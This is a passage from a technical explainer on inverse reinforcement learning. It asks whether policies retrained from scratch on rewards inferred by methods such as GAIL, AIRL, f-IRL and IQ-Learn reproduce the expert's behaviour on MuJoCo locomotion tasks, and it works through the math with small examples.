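# Training a policy from scratch on an inferred reward: how closely it matches the expert

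## What it means to train a new policy on an inferred reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Usually an engineer writes the formula for that number. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses recordings of an expert to infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. The most direct way to test the inferred reward is to train a new agent on it from scratch, without showing it the expert, and compare the agent's behaviour with the expert's.

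IRL is most appealing where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write it down. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, gives the example of particle accelerators, whose operators have spent decades building an intuition for a "good" beam. Most tests of retraining, though, use simulated robots, because researchers can easily train many agents in a simulator and score them all against a known standard.

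### The setting, with a hopping robot

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward through a two-dimensional world without falling over. Its *state* at any instant is a list of 11 numbers: its height, the angles of its torso and joints, and their velocities. Its *action* is three numbers, the torques at its three joints. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, and here the physics simulator implements that rule. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule for choosing actions. In practice it is a neural network that maps the state to a probability distribution from which the agent draws its action.

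After each step Hopper receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The benchmark's own formula adds the forward speed to a fixed bonus for staying upright and subtracts a small charge for large torques. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. The *discounted return* of an episode is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

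*Demonstrations* are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. In these Hopper studies, the expert is a trained policy rather than a human. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, followed the usual procedure of training an expert on the benchmark's true reward, recording its behavior, and then hiding that reward from the IRL algorithm. The number of recordings can be very small. For example, *BiCQL-ML* (2025) compares learning from ten expert trajectories with learning from one.

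One more definition matters for everything that follows. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each entry of $\rho_\pi$ times the corresponding reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function. Equal returns under one reward function don't imply equal occupancy measures, since two Hoppers can earn the same return with quite different gaits. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on an earlier theorem that each achievable occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure behaves exactly as the expert does.

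### The joint policy and the retrained policy

Most IRL algorithms repeat two steps, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes. They adjust the reward to better explain the demonstrations, then adjust the policy to earn more of the current reward, until neither changes much. In many methods, the first step amounts to lowering the reward for whatever still distinguishes the policy from the expert.

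The loop therefore produces a reward and a policy together. That policy is the *joint policy*. To retrain, the experimenter keeps only the reward, freezes it, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new, randomly initialised policy network until it stops improving. The result is the *retrained policy*. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, where they call the joint policy the "sampler" and the retrained policy the "relearner". They inferred rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips rather than from demonstrations.

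A policy trained jointly with the reward can differ from one retrained on the final reward because the joint policy learned from a long series of rewards. Each was adjusted in response to the mistakes the policy was making at the time, and the policy was already close to the expert when it began training on the last one. A retrained Hopper policy starts from random movement and has only that last reward to learn from. How much this matters depends on the algorithm. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that classical IRL methods solve the whole reinforcement learning problem afresh for every candidate reward, so they have in effect retrained many times before they finish. Newer methods save simulation time by making only a small policy update per reward update, so they don't provide the same assurance that retraining will work. Retraining on their rewards often fails, even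 in the environment where the expert made the demonstrations.

### Why anyone retrains

One reason to train a new policy is to test the reward. For the reason just given, a joint policy that hops well is only weak evidence that its reward describes hopping. McKinney and colleagues argue that studies that score only the joint policy can miss a reward that cannot train any other policy.

There are also practical reasons to train a new policy. An engineer may want to use a stronger learning algorithm or a different network than the one used during reward learning. The learner may also have a different body from the expert's, and Gammelli and colleagues note that the best policy for the expert need not be the best for an agent with other dynamics or abilities. Hopper's policy, for example, outputs three torques, so it cannot drive a robot with six joints. A reward for forward speed could carry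 over if it depends only on quantities both bodies have, but a reward network that takes Hopper's 11 numbers as input is as tied to Hopper as the policy is. Finally, the environment may change. A heavier leg or a slippery floor calls for different torques to achieve the same goal, although an inferred reward does not always remain a good guide under new dynamics.

These motives rest on a claim made by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, and quoted by Sapora and colleagues, that a reward defines a task better than any policy for it does and is the task's "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition". Their own illustration is a road network. Suppose it has 1,000 junctions with three roads leaving each. A policy for reaching one destination has to cover 3,000 combinations of junction and road, and policies for all destinations have to cover three million. A reward that scores each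 road needs only one set of 3,000 numbers, which a route planner can use to find a route to any destination.

The argument is convincing for roads. For simulated robots, it holds for the true reward, which McKinney and colleagues describe as close to a linear formula for HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot). It does not automatically hold for an inferred reward, which is often a neural network about as large as the policy and may have learned much that is unrelated to the task.

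Ho and Ermon question the need to learn a reward that does not itself tell the learner how to act. The goal is usually to act like the expert, and researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the actions their rewards lead to. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains the policy directly. McKinney and colleagues agree that someone who needs a passable policy in the exact training environment can keep the policy trained jointly with the reward and discard the reward. But they would call this policy learning, with the reward as a helpful bias during training, rather than reward learning.

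If the goal is only to control one Hopper on one floor, Ho and Ermon's argument seems right, and training a new policy would waste computation. But a good policy trained jointly with the reward is little evidence that the reward can be reused or that it describes what the expert was trying to do.

### Entropy and temperature

Many IRL methods assume that the expert acts somewhat randomly, and many retraining runs use an algorithm that rewards randomness. Both rest on *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. Entropy, written $\mathcal{H}$, is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, write the objective for an episode as

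$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\right].$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the *temperature*. As it approaches zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one. For a single decision between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the best policy under this objective picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, where $r$ is the action's reward. It picks the better action 73% of the time at temperature 1 and almost always at temperature 0.1.

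That expression depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, and Haarnoja and colleagues observe that one can always drop the temperature and divide the reward by it instead. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant therefore changes the best policy in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, though not in ordinary reinforcement learning. If an inferred reward ranks every behaviour correctly but is ten times too small, a new policy trained on it in the two-action example at temperature 1 takes the better action only 52% of the time.

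Entropy also explains why retraining should work. Ho and Ermon proved that if IRL may choose any reward function, with no penalty for complexity, then maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on the inferred reward yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's exactly. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the highest-entropy achievable occupancy measure that matches the expert's at every state and action. Each of these constraints has a Lagrange multiplier. The multipliers turn out to be the rewards, and IRL is the search for the right ones. Reinforcement learning with those rewards held fixed then recovers the solution of the original problem, which is unique because entropy is strictly concave.

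The proof covers finite sets of states and actions and assumes that both searches reach their optimum and that the expert's occupancy measure is fully known. Hopper, however, has continuous states, and the expert supplies only a few trajectories. Ho and Ermon call exact matching impractical because, with so few samples, it would forbid the learner from visiting any state missing from the recordings.

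### The benchmark tasks and the standard algorithms

Hopper is one of a family of locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each, a jointed body must travel forward. For scale, the last column of the table shows the average returns of agents trained directly on the true reward with PPO, an algorithm described below. These figures come from *GRACE* (2025), a study of IRL with language models.

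| Task | Simulated body | Torques per action | PPO's return in *GRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, two-dimensional | 3 | 2,212 |
| Walker2d | Two legs, two-dimensional | 6 | 2,675 |
| HalfCheetah | Two legs with a long back, two-dimensional | 6 | not listed |
| Ant | Four legs, three-dimensional | 8 | 6,239 |
| Humanoid | Human-like body, three-dimensional | 17 in the common version | 6,455 |

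Unlike the other environments, HalfCheetah does not end an episode when the body tips over, so a new policy that starts at random gets the full 1,000 steps even if it performs badly.

Nearly all the policy training in this literature uses one of three algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits each update so that the new policy's action probabilities stay close to the old policy's, on average over the states just visited. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1 (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Soft actor-critic (SAC), from Haarnoja and colleagues, maximises reward plus entropy and reuses old experience, whereas TRPO and PPO need fresh samples for each update.

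In the first version of SAC, the user had to set the temperature. *SACn* (2025) recounts that a later version adjusts it during training to keep the policy's entropy above a chosen minimum. The overall scale of an inferred reward should matter much less in that version, because the temperature can rise or fall with it.

### Potential-based shaping

Even a perfect IRL algorithm could not return the true reward with certainty, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since it makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. The most important family of equivalent rewards comes from *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the discounted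 change in potential:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Consider an episode of three steps, from $s_0$ through $s_1$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$. The added terms, each with its discount, come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2\,[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)].$$

Multiply out, and $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. What remains is $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. The sum telescopes. Here it is with $\gamma = 0.9$ and potentials of 2, 5, 3 and 0:

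| Step | Potential before and after | Added reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, then 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 5, then 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3 | −2.07 |
| 3 | 3, then 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3.0 | −2.43 |
| Total | | | −2.00 |

The shaping terms add up to minus the starting potential, so an episode that passed through states with potentials 1 and 4 instead of 5 and 3 would also total −2. The policy does not affect where an episode starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Shaping also leaves the entropy term unchanged, so the same argument applies to the maximum-entropy objective.

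If the final potential were not zero, the leftover $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)$ would depend on the state in which the policy finished. In Hopper, a policy that falls finishes in a quite different state from one that stays up. To avoid this, researchers usually set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Sapora and colleagues, who work without discounting, instead treat the starting state as the next state in the last step's added term, so that the added terms sum to exactly zero.

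Ng and colleagues proved the general result in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. Fu and colleagues conclude that an IRL algorithm cannot in general distinguish the true reward from a shaped version of it using an optimal expert's demonstrations, unless the designer restricts the kinds of reward the algorithm may learn.

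In the original environment, that ambiguity doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can greatly affect how fast a new agent finds it. If the potential of each state equals the best return achievable from there, and the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead. A badly chosen potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can produce rewards that mislead a new agent for most of its training. Because retraining runs are finite, two inferred rewards with the same optimal policies can still produce retrained Hopper policies of very different quality.

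## Choosing a reward that can be optimised on its own

How fast a new policy learns from a frozen reward matters only if it eventually learns the expert's behaviour. Some IRL algorithms return a reward that makes this happen, at least in theory. Others return a good policy trained jointly with the reward, but the reward was useful only for correcting that policy during training. The difference depends on how the algorithm searches for the reward, and a problem with one state and two actions is enough to show it.

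### The game between policy and reward

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat a large family of imitation methods as zero-sum games between a policy and a reward function. In the notation of Sapora and colleagues the game is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $f$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert. One player chooses $f$ to make the expert out-earn the learner by as much as possible. The other chooses $\pi$ to close the gap. Each $f$ has to stay between −1 and 1, since otherwise the first player could inflate any gap without limit.

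If the learner can choose any policy, the value of the game is zero, because copying the expert leaves no gap under any reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that a policy within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium falls short of the expert's true return by at most $2\epsilon T$ in an episode of $T$ steps, provided the true reward is among the functions the first player can choose. For 1,000 steps and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 20, where returns can range from −1,000 to 1,000. They give no similar guarantee for the reward.

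Equilibrium requires only that no policy earn more than the expert, and a reward of zero everywhere meets that condition.

Suppose the task is a single choice between actions A and B, with rewards $a$ and $b$, and the expert picks A 70% of the time and B 30%. The expert earns $0.7a + 0.3b$ on average, while the best policy earns the larger of $a$ and $b$, so the expert is optimal only if $a = b$. The equilibrium reward is therefore equal on both actions, which makes every policy optimal, and a new agent trained on it might settle on any split. No reward can make an agent that only maximises return prefer 70/30 to every other split.

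Adding an entropy bonus removes the problem. At temperature 1, the best policy picks A with probability $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$, which equals 70% exactly when $a - b = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Each reward gap now corresponds to one policy. Ho and Ermon prove the same result for many states, as described above.

### Solving for the best policy at every reward

A *dual* method changes the reward gradually and works out the best policy for each candidate reward. ("Dual variables" is another name for the Lagrange multipliers described above.) Maximum-entropy IRL is the standard example. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call its causal version the most popular formulation of IRL. The older, non-causal version suits deterministic dynamics, but it implies risk-seeking behaviour when transitions are random.

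Let $r_\theta$ be a reward function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $\pi_\theta$ be its *soft-optimal* policy, meaning the one that maximises reward plus entropy. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose $\theta$ to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible under $\pi_\theta$. The gradient of that log-likelihood is

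$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Each update raises the reward of whatever the expert does more often than $\pi_\theta$ and lowers the reward of whatever $\pi_\theta$ does more often than the expert. In the two-action task, equal starting rewards give a 50/50 policy. The expert picks A 20 percentage points more often than this policy does, so a step of size 1 adds 0.2 to A's reward and subtracts 0.2 from B's. The soft-optimal policy for the new rewards is 60/40. The next two steps bring it to 65/35 and 67/33, and the updates shrink towards zero as the difference between the two rewards approaches 0.85.

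This procedure supports retraining because $\pi_\theta$ depends only on the current reward. If the algorithm stops when $\pi_\theta$ matches the expert, then freezing $r_\theta$ and training a new policy at the same temperature means solving the same problem as in the algorithm's last round. Entropy makes the solution unique, so the new policy should be $\pi_\theta$ again, apart from training error. Sapora and colleagues add that classical methods of this type have worked well for retraining in robotics, computer vision and human-computer interaction.

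Without entropy, the policy in a dual method is unstable even before retraining. As soon as A's reward is slightly higher than B's, the best policy is to always pick A. The algorithm then lowers A's reward, and the best policy switches to B. Swamy and colleagues observe this rapid switching in general, and note that the average of all the policies from the run is still close to equilibrium. In the two-action task, that average would approach 70/30, but no single reward from the run would reproduce it.

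The guarantee also depends on which rewards the algorithm can consider. If $r_\theta$ is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, the gradient is zero once the policy and the expert have the same average features. Their true returns are then equal if the true reward is also a weighted sum of those features, but may differ greatly otherwise. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, two methods limited to such rewards produced Ant policies that scored worse than random actions.

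A neural network avoids that restriction but has weaker theoretical guarantees. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Zeng and colleagues prove that every point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum, and that maximum likelihood is then the dual of maximum-entropy IRL. For a network, they prove only that their algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, in a number of steps that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for tolerance $\epsilon$. The reward at that point may not be the one that best explains the expert.

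Their algorithm alternates one policy improvement with one reward update, rather than solving the reinforcement learning problem in full each time. It sets the step sizes so that the policy converges faster than the reward changes. A dual method can therefore need fairly little compute, but its policy must stay close to the soft-optimal one for the current reward.

### Taking small steps on both sides

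In a *primal* method, the policy changes gradually and the reward adjusts to the current policy. GAIL and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, from Fu and colleagues) update both the policy and the reward in small steps. GAIL trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that separates the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and turns its output into a reward. Each round takes one gradient step on the discriminator and one TRPO step on the policy.

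This is a sound way to train a policy. Swamy and colleagues show that, with idealised versions of the two steps and finitely many states, primal and dual methods both find a near-equilibrium policy in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. But a primal algorithm never tests what policy its last reward would produce by itself.

The two-action task shows what can go wrong. Suppose the joint policy has reached 80/20, so it picks A slightly more often than the expert, who picks it 70% of the time. Write $D$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a choice came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that it came from the learner.) With equal amounts of data from the expert and the policy, the best estimate is $0.7/(0.7+0.8) = 0.47$ for A and $0.3/(0.3+0.2) = 0.60$ for B. GAIL's reward in this notation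 is $-\log(1-D)$, which is 0.63 for A and 0.92 for B.

The frozen reward is right as a correction to the joint policy, which should pick B a little more often, but it is badly wrong as a description of the expert. The expert picks B 30% of the time, and the joint policy was only ten percentage points off when the reward was frozen. A new agent that maximises the frozen reward picks B every time, and one trained on it at temperature 1 picks B 57% of the time.

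Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function" that gives a direction for updating the current policy. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability of adversarial methods to such local rewards, and propose a way to obtain a dual method's guarantee using small policy steps.

### Why GAIL's final reward is flat

It might seem that the difficulty would disappear if GAIL trained to perfection. It gets worse. For a fixed policy, the discriminator maximises

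$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

At each state-action pair, the quantity to maximise is $\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner there. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

If the learner matches the expert exactly, then $\rho_\pi = \rho_E$ and GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. The reward is then $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69, for every action in every state. The closer the imitation, the less the final reward helps to choose between actions. Fu and colleagues reject the discriminator as a reward for this reason.

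The constant can still affect how long an episode lasts. In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, a constant reward doesn't depend on whether the robot moves forward, but +0.69 per step encourages it to stay up. If the reward is $\log D$ instead, the constant is −0.69, and the best policy is to fall over as soon as possible.

A real run stops before the discriminator is completely flat, and the remaining signal resembles the 80/20 case, a correction for the errors the last policy still makes. The formula for $D^*$ also does not determine the output in states that neither the expert nor the learner visits. The network extrapolates there, and a randomly initialised policy may well spend its first episodes in such states.

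Entropy could in principle rescue some signal. GAIL's full objective includes an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$, but Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on every task except Reacher, a simulated arm, where they used 0.001. A related objective, which Diwan and colleagues build on, shows what the bonus contributes. The learner maximises its entropy minus $\beta$ times a measure of its distance from the expert's occupancy measure (the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the optimal reward is

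$$r^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a)}.$$

In the two-action task with $\beta = 9$, the best policy is 68/32, slightly more random than the expert. The logarithms are 0.026 for A and −0.059 for B. Multiplying them by 9 gives rewards of 0.24 and −0.53, a gap of 0.76, which makes 68/32 optimal at temperature 1. As $\beta$ grows, the logarithms shrink towards zero, but the gap between the rewards approaches 0.85, the value that maximum-entropy IRL finds. A nearly flat discriminator can therefore encode the full reward if the algorithm multiplies its logarithms by a large enough number, which GAIL without entropy does not do.

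### AIRL's discriminator

AIRL solves the flatness problem by building the policy's own action probability into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $f$ is a learned function, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a number that the algorithm reads off the current policy. The reward for the policy is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\log D - \log(1 - D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

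The average of $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy. Training the policy is therefore maximum-entropy reinforcement learning at temperature 1, with $f$ as the reward.

At equilibrium this discriminator also outputs 0.5 everywhere. Now, though, an output of 0.5 means that $\exp f(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)$, and since the policy has become the expert,

$$f^*(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s).$$

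Retraining requires freezing $f$ alone, because $f$ varies while the combined reward $f - \log\pi$ is flat. The entropy term then comes from the new policy. Freezing the whole discriminator, which includes the old policy's probabilities, would make the reward zero everywhere.

What does $f$ look like before equilibrium? Setting AIRL's discriminator equal to the best possible one, $D^*$, and solving for $f$ gives

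$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log \frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)},$$

where $\rho_E(s)$ and $\rho_\pi(s)$ measure how often the expert and the current policy visit the state. With only one state the last term is zero, so in the two-action task AIRL's rewards are already ln 0.7 and ln 0.3 while the joint policy is still at 80/20. GAIL's reward at that moment favoured B. In Hopper the last term matters. It is a bonus for states that the current policy visits too rarely, and it makes $f$ partly a local correction, as GAIL's reward is, until the two sets of visits agree.

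In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) object to AIRL on closely related grounds. Fu and colleagues had argued that AIRL's updates follow the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL. Ni and colleagues checked the derivation and found that the two gradients agree only at the global optimum, when the policy already matches the expert and the discriminator is perfect. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) proves an equivalence during training, but assumes that $f$ and the policy are already soft-optimal for the current reward. A method that takes small policy steps doesn't ensure that.

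This may explain why authors classify AIRL differently. Ni and colleagues group it with maximum-entropy IRL, as a method whose final reward determines a policy. Sapora and colleagues group it with GAIL because of the small steps. Both groupings are reasonable, because AIRL aims for a reward that a new policy could learn from but guarantees nothing about the reward it has when training stops before the optimum.

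### Retraining on the expert's log-probabilities

Suppose AIRL does reach its optimum, and an experimenter trains a new policy on $r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ at temperature 1. The *soft values* of the problem show what happens. The soft Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for an action plus all discounted future reward and entropy under the best policy, and $V(s)$ is the corresponding value of the state. They satisfy

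$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a),$$

and the soft-optimal policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. The soft value is the logarithm of the number that makes the action probabilities sum to one, as Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, point out.

Try $V = 0$ in every state. The first equation then gives $Q(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. Putting this into the second gives

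$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0,$$

which agrees with the guess. With a discount factor below 1 the equations have only one solution, so this is it, and the soft-optimal policy is $\exp(\log \pi_E(a \mid s) - 0) = \pi_E(a \mid s)$. The retrained policy is the expert. For continuous actions an integral replaces the sum and the argument is the same.

The temperature has to be right, however. These are the soft-optimal policies for the two-action task:

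| Frozen rewards for A and B | Temperature | New policy (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | No entropy | Any split |
| Equal | 1 | 50/50 |
| ln 0.7 and ln 0.3 | 2 | 60/40 |
| ln 0.7 and ln 0.3 | 1 | 70/30 |
| ln 0.7 and ln 0.3 | 0.1 | Nearly 100/0 |

For robots, a low temperature may do little harm. If the expert draws its torques from a normal distribution with the same spread in every state, and episodes have a fixed length, lowering the temperature narrows the spread but leaves the average torques unchanged. The policy no longer matches the expert's action probabilities, but the gait might be just as good. A low temperature does more harm if the expert's choice is more certain in some states than in others. The reward $\log\pi_E$ is highest where that choice is nearly certain, so an agent with little or no entropy bonus has an incentive to steer towards those states, even if the expert rarely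 goes there.

At temperature 1, the success of retraining can be explained more directly. The new policy maximises the expected discounted sum of $\log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. In each state, the average of that difference over the policy's own actions is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi_E$. This average is zero if the two policies agree in that state and negative otherwise. Any departure from the expert is therefore penalised immediately, in the state where it occurs, so the new policy never has to plan ahead. Fu and colleagues identify $\log \pi_E$ with the expert's *advantage function*, which measures how much better or worse each action is than the state's overall value. If the expert was itself soft-optimal at temperature 1, $\log \pi_E$ is the true reward shaped with the ideal potential.

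In theory, AIRL's state-action reward at the optimum should be about the easiest reward to retrain on in the original environment. If retraining fails there, the cause must be approximation, such as a discriminator fitted to only a few trajectories, or the way training proceeded. Training may stop while $f$ still contains corrections for the last jointly trained policy, and it never exposes $f$ to the behaviour of a policy starting from scratch.

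A drawback of using $\log \pi_E$ as the reward is that training on it gives back the same action probabilities in any environment, because the derivation above does not depend on the dynamics. The reward contains exactly what the expert's policy contains, so the claim that a reward is more succinct or transferable than a policy does not apply to it. Fu and colleagues call it "entangled" for this reason, and developed a state-only variant for use when the dynamics change.

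### f-IRL and the stationary reward

A discriminator can guide reward learning without itself becoming the reward. In f-IRL, Ni and colleagues keep a separate reward network $r_\theta(s)$, which depends only on the state, and use the discriminator just to measure how far the learner's state visits are from the expert's. Their loss is an *f-divergence*, a family of distance measures between distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. Its gradient with respect to the reward parameters is

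$$\nabla_\theta L_f = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}_{\tau}\big(M(\tau),\, \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big).$$

Here $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward along a trajectory $\tau$, and $M(\tau)$ is the total of $h_f(\rho_E/\rho_\theta)$ over the states it passes through.

The covariance is over trajectories of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Here $\rho_\theta$ is that policy's distribution over states, $\alpha$ is the temperature and $T$ is the episode length. The function $h_f$ depends on the divergence. If $u = \rho_E/\rho_\theta$, then $h_f(u)$ is $-u$ for the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, $1-\log u$ for the reverse and $-\log(1+u)$ for Jensen–Shannon.

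In a batch of Hopper episodes under the forward divergence, some episodes pass through many states that the expert visits more often than the learner, so their ratios are high and their $M(\tau)$ is strongly negative. If increasing some parameter would raise the reward mainly on those episodes, the covariance for that parameter is negative, and gradient descent increases the parameter. This raises the reward along trajectories that look more like the expert's. An ordinary discriminator $D$ on states gives the ratio as $D/(1-D)$.

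When the learner's state visits match the expert's, the ratio is 1 everywhere and $M(\tau)$ is the same for every trajectory. The covariance of a constant with anything is zero, so f-IRL's gradient is zero and $r_\theta$ keeps the values it has reached. The gradient of maximum-entropy IRL is also zero at a match, and its learned reward is kept too. In GAIL, the discriminator becomes constant at a match, so the reward does as well.

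Ni and colleagues call such a reward *stationary*, meaning that it does not depend on the current policy and that a policy trained on it from scratch until convergence will match the expert. The argument is the same as for dual methods. Each reward update assumes that the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward, and retraining at the same temperature should find that policy again.

f-IRL matches only the states the expert visits. In the two-action task, a state-only reward has to treat A and B alike, so the retrained policy picks each half the time even though its state visits match perfectly. This matters less for MuJoCo robots, whose states include velocities, because the effect of a torque shows up in the next state. The practical algorithm also departs from the theory. In the robot-arm experiments, it trained SAC for only ten episodes between rounds of reward updates, starting from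 the previous networks and keeping the old data. Zeng and colleagues note that f-IRL has no proof of convergence to support this shortcut. When learning from expert trajectories, the algorithm also mixed them into the covariance, which biases the gradient until the two distributions agree. Still, when Ni and colleagues trained new SAC agents from scratch on the inferred rewards, the agents came close to the expert on most tasks.

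### Methods that learn a Q-function

Another group of methods avoids the game by learning only a soft Q-function. The best known, IQ-Learn (2021), starts from the same entropy-regularised game over a reward and a policy. A soft Q-function determines both, so the game becomes a single optimisation problem over $Q$. With discrete actions, the policy is $\exp Q$ rescaled to sum to one.

The user ends up with a Q-function and a policy, and still has to recover the reward by rearranging the first of the soft-value equations:

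$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

If $Q$ were exact, a new policy trained on this reward at the right temperature would match the expert. Adding any function of the state to $Q$ does not change the policy and changes the recovered reward only by a potential-based shaping term.

Recovering the reward is difficult because it includes an expectation over next states. Diwan and colleagues point out that computing this expectation takes a model of the dynamics, which IQ-Learn does not learn. In a deterministic simulator, one observed transition is enough to compute it, so an experimenter could label each step of retraining with $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. Those labels would still contain the errors in $Q$. Zeng and colleagues consider the recovered reward inaccurate, because the learned Q-function depends on the environment's dynamics and satisfies the soft-value equations only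 approximately.

A small error in $Q$ can cause a large error in the recovered reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that earns a steady 3 per step has values near 300, ignoring entropy. The recovered reward is the difference between two numbers of about that size, so a 1% error in either is as large as the reward itself. The original policy can still work well if the errors are similar for all the actions in a state, since it depends only on differences between actions. But a new agent trained on the recovered reward is affected even then, because the errors change from state to state and add up along its path.

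## Running the retraining experiment

All of these methods produce a reward function, which the experimenter tests by freezing it and training a new policy on it. This involves half a dozen choices, some of which can make a good reward look useless or a useless one look good. They are described below in roughly the order they come up.

### Freezing the reward

The experimenter should fix the rule for choosing a reward checkpoint before training starts. Taking the last one is fine, but picking the one whose joint policy scored best under the true reward uses information that IRL should not have. The rule matters most for adversarial methods. When Diwan and colleagues plotted every seed of their Ant runs, GAIL's returns fluctuated throughout training, while those of their own method climbed fairly steadily. The final GAIL reward therefore probably depends a good deal on when training stopped.

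Next comes the choice of output. AIRL offers three candidates, because its full version splits $f$ into a reward term $g$ and a potential $h$:

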